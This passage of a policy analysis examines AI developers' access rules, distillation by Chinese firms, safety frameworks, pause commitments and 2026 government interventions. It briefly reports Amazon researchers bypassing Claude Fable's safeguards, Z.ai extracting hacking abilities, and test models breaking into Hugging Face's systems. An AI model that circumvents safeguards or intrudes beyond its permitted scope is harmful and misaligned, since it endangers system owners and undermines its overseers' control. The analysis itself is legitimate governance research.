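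For hacking, the estimates of s are reasonably firm for a given model and month, but they go out of date. For biology there is no usable figure, because CAISI's test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. For propaganda, s is probably close to 1. OpenAI found that some posts from a batch of AI-generated propaganda got tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and that the popularity of the posting account probably mattered more than the use of AI.

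### Rival developers and distillation

A developer barred from Claude may want it for distillation rather than ordinary work. In distillation, a developer sends a strong "teacher" model a large set of questions and trains a "student" model on the answers. The student learns much of what the teacher can do at a fraction of the cost. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects to rivals that do it secretly, on a huge scale, and through fake accounts.

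In September 2026 Anthropic reported that seven Chinese developers had run campaigns since its first disclosure in February. It counted exchanges (a request and Claude's reply) for five of them. The counts cover different periods, so the daily averages are easier to compare than the totals.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | more than 151 million | about 1.6 million |
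| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | more than 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | more than 23 million | about 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | more than 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | more than 400,000 | about 20,000 |

When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Z.ai tried to extract Claude Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American developer's best model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. This is the best evidence of someone choosing a model for its lax rules, and both models came from developers inside the regime. If regime members differ in strictness, some blocked users will move from one member to another.

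Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers without telling the customers. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. A person who left Claude for Moonshot's Kimi may still have been using Claude, presumably with its refusals. Customers of one fraudulent reseller paid for Claude and got a different model. Counts of users by product name can therefore overstate or understate how many users moved to another developer's model.

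Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses, but other evidence is consistent with its claims. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google detected more than 100,000 prompts designed to copy Gemini's reasoning. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that federal investigations found major Chinese developers harvesting American models' outputs through fraudulent accounts.

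It is less certain how much distillation has helped the outsiders. The committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to it. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, and that dangerous abilities can carry over even when the exchanges hardly touch on them. But Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) argues that the simplest explanation for Z.ai's results is that the company is very good at its work and has developed this line of models since 2021. Both explanations could be true. Access controls keep s lower for everyone if distillation matters a great deal, because they slow the outsiders down. If it matters little, Anthropic's ownership ban protects its revenue more than the public.

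Anthropic also argues that a distilled model does not inherit the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible, because the student learns from the teacher's answers and not from the filters around the teacher. But a distilled model can still have safeguards of its own. Z.ai used Claude's outputs, and its GLM-5.2 still refused most plainly malicious hacking requests.

### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

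In July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said officials had found traces of American models in Chinese systems and that the government could impose sanctions on the companies responsible. Four days after the reports, 25 companies published a letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Mistral among the signatories and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign.

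The letter, which does not mention China, asks policymakers not to treat distillation in itself as theft and to address unlawful extraction through narrower laws. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further in an interview, saying that American firms should be free to use Chinese models and that claims of hidden backdoors in them were a misconception. Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open-weight model, and all the model developers that signed already publish weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to cheap Chinese alternatives.

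The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. A model may be harder to remove, because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The committee wants the United States to develop its own open-weight alternatives, find out where Chinese models are in use, and penalise illicit extraction.

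The argument for restrictions is strongest on data security and dependence. It is weak on displacement, because an American ban would mainly affect firms that chose Chinese models for their price, while a ransomware gang would keep using the copy it had already downloaded. A narrower measure against fake accounts would at least target people who are evading a developer's rules.

China might restrict the supply of open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi Jinping called in a July speech for both open-source AI and security and control, and concludes that Beijing has not settled the balance between them. If China stopped publishing the weights of its strongest models, s would fall with each new generation of American models, though the Chinese models already published would remain available.

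### How to measure displacement

A router such as OpenRouter could measure d better than any single developer, because it sees the same customer's requests to many developers. It could count how often a customer whose request one model refuses sends the same request to another developer's model within a day. Some people routinely try several models, so the router would also need to count how often customers do this after the first model answers. Suppose customers repeat 600 of 2,000 refused requests (30%) with another developer, and 200 of 2,000 answered ones (10%). Refusals would then account for about 20 percentage points, with a margin of error between two and three points. The router could publish only the totals, without showing anyone the requests. It could also use its records from June 2026 to see where Fable's customers went.

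Developers could compare scrambled identifiers of banned customers, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, to measure how often someone banned by one participating developer turns up at another. The comparison would miss customers who move to developers that don't take part.

To estimate s, researchers would need to give people the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, randomly assign them a model from a developer inside or outside the regime, and compare how many in each group finish. Current tests mostly have the model work alone, while a real offender can correct it, try again, or use a second model.

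These studies would all miss a person who downloads a model and works offline. Police sometimes seize such people's computers, and the files on them might show which services the owner tried first. Leaked records could also help, as they did with the attack service vDOS.

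## Whether commitments last when competitors stay out

A developer that loses customers to a competitor has a reason to loosen its rules, which can weaken a voluntary regime from the inside. Testing and delay put similar pressure on a company before it has sold anything. Some of the best public figures on how much time and computing power these measures take come from August 2026, after models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company also put its largest planned run on hold and added automated monitors that use about 20% as much computing power as the work they watch.

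Monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work, not to the company's total, so *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) overstates it as "a fifth of the machine". If the monitored work takes 30 of every 100 units of a company's computing power, the monitors need about six more. A rival that skips the monitoring can use those six units for training or for customers.

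Under this pressure a company may loosen its rules until they are no stricter than those of its least careful competitor. *Trading Up* (1995), by the political scientist David Vogel, explains why the opposite can happen. His best-known example is California's limits on car exhaust, which were stricter than the national ones. Car makers built cleaner cars to keep selling in such a large market, and in 1990 Congress raised the national standard to California's. German car makers that already built cleaner cars for American buyers also supported stricter rules in Europe, which would hurt their French and Italian rivals more. For AI, Vogel's account suggests that outsiders will eventually copy the leaders.

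Car makers had to meet California's rules to sell there, but an AI developer can sell a model without copying another company's safety framework. The comparison therefore holds only where customers or laws demand the same practices.

### The clauses about rivals

Three leading developers have included clauses about their competitors' behaviour in their safety frameworks. The clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the most detailed. Anthropic had a similar clause in a footnote until February 2026, when it rewrote its policy.

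| Framework | When the company may do less | Limits on doing less |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards | OpenAI must confirm this rigorously, judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | None stated |
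| Anthropic, until February 2026 | A rival reaches a dangerous capability, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | At any time, for the measures it recommends to the whole industry | If rivals' risks play a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve |

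OpenAI and Google DeepMind give much the same reason, which is that once a dangerous model is available without safeguards, another developer's safeguards protect the public less. This is the weakest-link problem, and the reasoning is sound for harms of that kind. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause nevertheless drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

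OpenAI's promise to remain "more protective than the other AI developer" means little if the other developer has no protections. The stricter condition is that the overall risk must not meaningfully rise, but several companies could each meet it while together raising the risk a good deal. For example, if one reckless release puts the chance of a disaster at 2% a year, and five other developers then relax their safeguards, each adding 0.2 percentage points, the total chance rises to 3%, even though each developer can call its own addition small.

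OpenAI does not seem to have used its escape clause, nor Anthropic its old footnote, and a company that can rewrite its whole framework has little need of either. OpenAI would have to announce any change it made under the clause, and in its August statement it cited its own accident and its own model's abilities as reasons to tighten its safeguards. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen".

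### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. According to Williams and Freund, this was how the policy was meant to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The promise was unilateral, so it applied whatever competitors did.

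Anthropic (2026) gave competition as only one of its reasons for dropping the promise. The company had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but they did not. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and it doubted that any company could meet the highest security standard alone. It could have formally kept the promise by writing easy requirements for the higher levels, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. It was blunter with Business Insider, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, as Firstpost reports.

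The promise had worked when, by Anthropic's account, the cost was reasonable: the company activated stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025. But that same month it also narrowed the requirement by amending a footnote. Its security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, whereas before, the only insiders it did not have to stop were highly sophisticated ones working for a state (Anthropic, 2026).

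The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some of them conclude that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything, and ask why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. This answers the suggestion that it has ruled out pausing, but a company is always free to pause, and the critics wanted an obligation to do so.

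The criticism returned in November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's planned public share sale. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organisers cited the February change as evidence. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, but because the signers' views were so mixed, that number is poor evidence of how many object to the February change.

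Anthropic replaced its old promise with commitments that depend on what its competitors do. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it does not apply in a close race. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match them or delay until it can. This second commitment does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make such an argument. Anthropic and OpenAI are close rivals, so neither commitment is likely to apply soon.

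### OpenAI's pause over Astra

OpenAI made a similar promise to stop and had to act on it in 2026. Under its framework, a model's hacking ability is Critical if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks without human help. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

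On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for its unreleased model Astra. It slowed the model's development, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Some Astra training continued in environments that met new security rules, while a significant number of other tasks stayed on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level. Two days later it released the model with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

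OpenAI's slowdown is evidence against the view that no company can hold back alone, which the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested in February, according to Semafor. Six months later, OpenAI held back while its competitors kept selling. But only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release. OpenAI had also just had an embarrassing accident, so it might have tightened its controls without any framework.

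It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to the letter, because OpenAI decides what counts as an adequate safeguard. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, argue from the framework's text that the company could still deploy dangerous models. An internal safety group makes recommendations under the framework, but OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. The people who apply the framework may change too. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI denies.

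Other changes at OpenAI went the opposite way before Astra, and none of them required a rival without safeguards. In April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion risks under its framework and left them to its usage rules and misuse investigations. The Decoder mentioned reports from about that time that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

### What competitors copied

Safety frameworks spread quickly. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic attributes the spread to its own example, though the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. By 2025 the evaluator METR had counted 12 companies with a published framework, including smaller developers such as Cohere, Magic and South Korea's Naver. Some of the borrowing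 is explicit. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI compares its reports on capabilities and safeguards to Anthropic's, and credits Meta with helping to inform its criteria for which risks to track.

All 12 companies had signed the Seoul commitments, so frameworks spread among developers that had promised to write one. None of the 12 is Chinese. The clearest Chinese counterpart came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, which published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets red lines that a model must not cross and yellow lines that give early warning. The idea has therefore reached China, but the laboratory does not face the commercial pressure that Alibaba does.

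Staged release has spread further. In September OpenAI at first limited Astra to businesses so that they could fix flaws. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this with Anthropic's restriction of Mythos. Z.ai, an open-weight developer, took a similar step when it delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. Holding a model back can win favour with the governments and large companies that get it first, so a developer may lose little by copying the practice.

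Outside evaluators working inside AI companies are a newer example. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, with rules on conflicts of interest and settling disputes. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Both companies had signed the White House Accord, which promised an outside auditor, a few weeks before Anthropic's announcement, so neither was simply copying the other.

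### What the law has fixed in place

Vogel's mechanism depends on a law that shuts companies out of a market if they don't comply, and weak versions of such a law now exist. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York has passed a similar law, and the EU's code of practice also calls for a framework from developers of the most advanced models. Williams and Freund describe the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for all three. A practice that began with one company has become a legal duty for its largest competitors, much as Vogel would expect.

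But these laws do more to ensure that a framework exists than to keep it strict. A developer in California may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the California law took effect. It covers its legal duties in a separate compliance document. OpenAI (2026) has also published one, and keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Both companies can still rewrite those extra practices when they become expensive.

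The California law also reaches few outsiders. It applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a seventeenth of that computing power, and Z.ai's 2025 revenue was about a fifth of the threshold. California's exhaust limits had no such exemption for the car makers that most needed limits.

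### Which commitments have lasted

Since 2023, companies have mostly kept, and often copied, commitments they can carry out alone at moderate cost, such as publishing a framework, filtering requests about biological weapons and giving a model to defenders first. Commitments that would make a developer stop have fared worse. Anthropic removed its promise to stop before it had to act on it, and OpenAI acted alone for less than a month.

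Outsiders did not obviously cause the loosening. The strongest Chinese models trail by months, and a two-week pause would not let them catch up. The competitors that can overtake Anthropic or OpenAI within weeks are each other and Google, and all three belong to the same regimes. Bringing Alibaba and DeepSeek into those regimes would not remove the pressure unless the members also agreed on when everyone must stop. No existing regime includes such an agreement, since each company sets its own limit. OpenAI now proposes something closer to one in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, with laboratories pacing development through collective action and governments changing the incentives and helping to monitor the results.

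## Governments that overrule a company's worldwide policy

A company's home government can change the company's worldwide rules much faster than competitors can. In 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, had OpenAI limit the release of one of its models, and barred Anthropic from military work after it refused to allow two uses of Claude. The first two decisions directly affected customers abroad, whose own governments took no part in them.

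### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It put Fable on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking, and gave Mythos, which has fewer, only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive that required it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

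Export controls can apply within a country because giving a foreigner access to controlled technology there may count as exporting it (a "deemed export"). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes what it calls the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm warns that companies may also have to control internal software that passes a foreign employee's requests to such a model.

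According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had to comply at once and had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An American firm might have German and American engineers using one account, and their requests would look alike. Anthropic's existing identity checks were little help because they supported a rule about where customers are and who owns them. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running.

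The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic later learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, adds that a well-known figure claimed on X on 10 June to have defeated the model's safety controls.

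Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and that nobody had shown it leading to harm. It argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling a model over such a finding would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

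Anthropic then tested other models and reported that several less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried wrote the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, foreigners could get this particular help elsewhere despite the order. But Anthropic ran these tests to defend itself. The government published no evidence, and it may have worried that the same method would get Fable to do more dangerous work than the Amazon report contained.

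### What Anthropic changed to get the models back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline. Anthropic and the government were still discussing when to restore Mythos to Glasswing's foreign partners.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Anthropic passes those requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A programmer in Kenya is therefore subject to restrictions that Anthropic added to settle a dispute with Washington. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's own testers at CAISI had judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, so it is hard to see why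 the old ones justified a withdrawal.

Anthropic also committed to giving the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, telling officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and showing them its misuse reports before publication. It promised staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard. GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying his side had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". No law required developers to get approval before selling a model.

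### Approved customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. It first offered the model to a small group of customers, at the government's request. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the government had to clear these customers. OpenAI described a milder arrangement, in which it shared the customers' names and the government gave feedback.

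OpenAI's own safety framework did not require a halt. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one, so OpenAI judged that it had not reached the Critical level for hacking. The limited release was legally voluntary, though OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The company called the release a short-term step and said such a process should not become the "long-term default".

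Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained that this informal licensing had no consistent rules. Applicants could not know what would count in their favour, and a rejected applicant could not appeal. The pre-release review that followed in August has not fixed these problems, because its terms are still unpublished.

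### The Pentagon and the two refused uses

Anthropic had more success in refusing its home government as a customer. According to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

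In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance of Americans and on weapons that act without human control. It argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons. The surveillance limit does not protect a Brazilian whose messages American intelligence collects, which supports the critics who doubt that a company under American influence can make fair rules for the whole world.

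Anthropic could not technically enforce either limit. Once Claude is installed on a military system, the company cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A developer that puts a closed model on a government's own system therefore has to trust the user to respect the contract, much as it would with an open-weight model.

On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk" or compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

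Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to end all business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to phase Claude out. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time.

### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, so the company brought two cases. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse tracks both, the California case under *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* and the case in the federal appeals court in Washington under *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

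| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon relied on | A statute on military purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| First ruling | 26 March: preliminary injunction for Anthropic | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the government acted unlawfully | 25 September: Pentagon wins 2–1 |
| Next step | Lin orders a permanent injunction | 13 October: Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

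In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, but argued that it could not trust Anthropic, citing the company's criticism in the press. Lin held that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic a hearing before punishing it. She also doubted that the Pentagon feared sabotage, because one of its senior officials had written to Anthropic on 4 March that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

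The Washington court gave much more weight to the Pentagon's judgment. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to prevent uses the Pentagon considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In its April ruling, the court had called the financial risk to one company "relatively contained" compared with the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict.

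The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, while Lin's ruling covers the wider ban. Morse (2026) expects the full Washington court to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Anthropic warns in its petition, as summarised in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

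The label may affect more business than it legally covers. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. But Anthropic's refusal also brought in customers. The April ruling, excerpted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), cites a message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude was second in the app store.

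### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

A company can also enforce its terms against a foreign state. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls, many of them on servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft ordered an outside review. The reviewers relied on the company's own business records and did not open the customer's files.

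On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had supported parts of the reporting and that the company had switched off some of the unit's storage and AI services. He said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country, a rule that protects more people than the limit Anthropic defended in Washington.

Microsoft could withdraw the services because it ran them, but it acted only after journalists told it what to look for. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings out of the Netherlands and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Withdrawing the services kept Microsoft's technology out of the surveillance but may have done little to stop the surveillance itself.

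### Changes that stop at one border

When a foreign government overrules a company's policy, the company usually changes it only in that country. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy but kept it available elsewhere. It restored access four weeks later, after adding an age check for users in Italy and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training.

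Sometimes a company withholds a product before any regulator has acted. In 2024 Meta excluded people and companies based in the EU from the licence for the versions of its open-weight Llama 3.2 that can interpret images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Europeans could still get a copy from someone else, without having to disguise their location as Italians did when they were blocked from ChatGPT.

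### When an order reaches everyone

The June order had worldwide effect because export control law gave the US government power over Anthropic, and Anthropic ran the models on servers it could switch off. The order was aimed only at foreigners, but it cut off Americans too because Anthropic found it too hard to separate the two groups. Bradford's Brussels effect similarly depends on companies finding it too hard to keep different standards in different places.

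If Anthropic had been able to check nationality reliably, it could have kept its American customers and cut off everyone else. The cutoff might then have lasted much longer, since fewer American businesses would have complained. The identity checks that help a company enforce its own rules would therefore also make it easier for a government to sustain such an order.

A company can more easily resist a government that wants it to supply something. The Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but it never used the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide the model without the two limits, so no court has decided whether the Act allows this. The government also still wanted Anthropic's newest technology. Lin noted reports that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos in April, weeks after Trump ordered agencies to drop the company.

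Israel had even less power over Microsoft than the Pentagon had over Anthropic, but both customers had other suppliers. A company that refuses to take part in something it considers wrong can prevent a state from doing it only if nobody else offers a good enough product.

### What foreign governments and customers did

Europe and Canada reacted quickly to the June order. The European Commission said that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty". She urged swift adoption of measures to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign technology.

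Anthropic had given Canada's government access to Mythos earlier that month, and the government lost it along with everyone else. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call" (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*). Cohere competes with Anthropic, so Gomez benefits if customers agree with him.

Governments had already begun to invest in sovereign AI, meaning models and computing power under a country's own control. In 2025 the EU announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres, and Swiss public universities released Apertus, a model whose weights anyone can download. Apertus is far less capable than the leading American models, and such projects still rely largely on American chips, which the US government also controls. But chips that are already installed keep working after an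 export ban, whereas a provider can cut off access to a closed model the same day.

Downloading an open-weight model is a much cheaper precaution, and nobody can withdraw the downloaded copy. A hospital in Toronto that uses Claude could keep one on its own computers as a backup. Even if it were four to ten months behind the leading models, it would be good enough for most of the hospital's work. No public figures show how many customers did this after June. Most had no urgent need for a backup then, because Anthropic's other models still worked, but an order covering all American models would make one more urgent.
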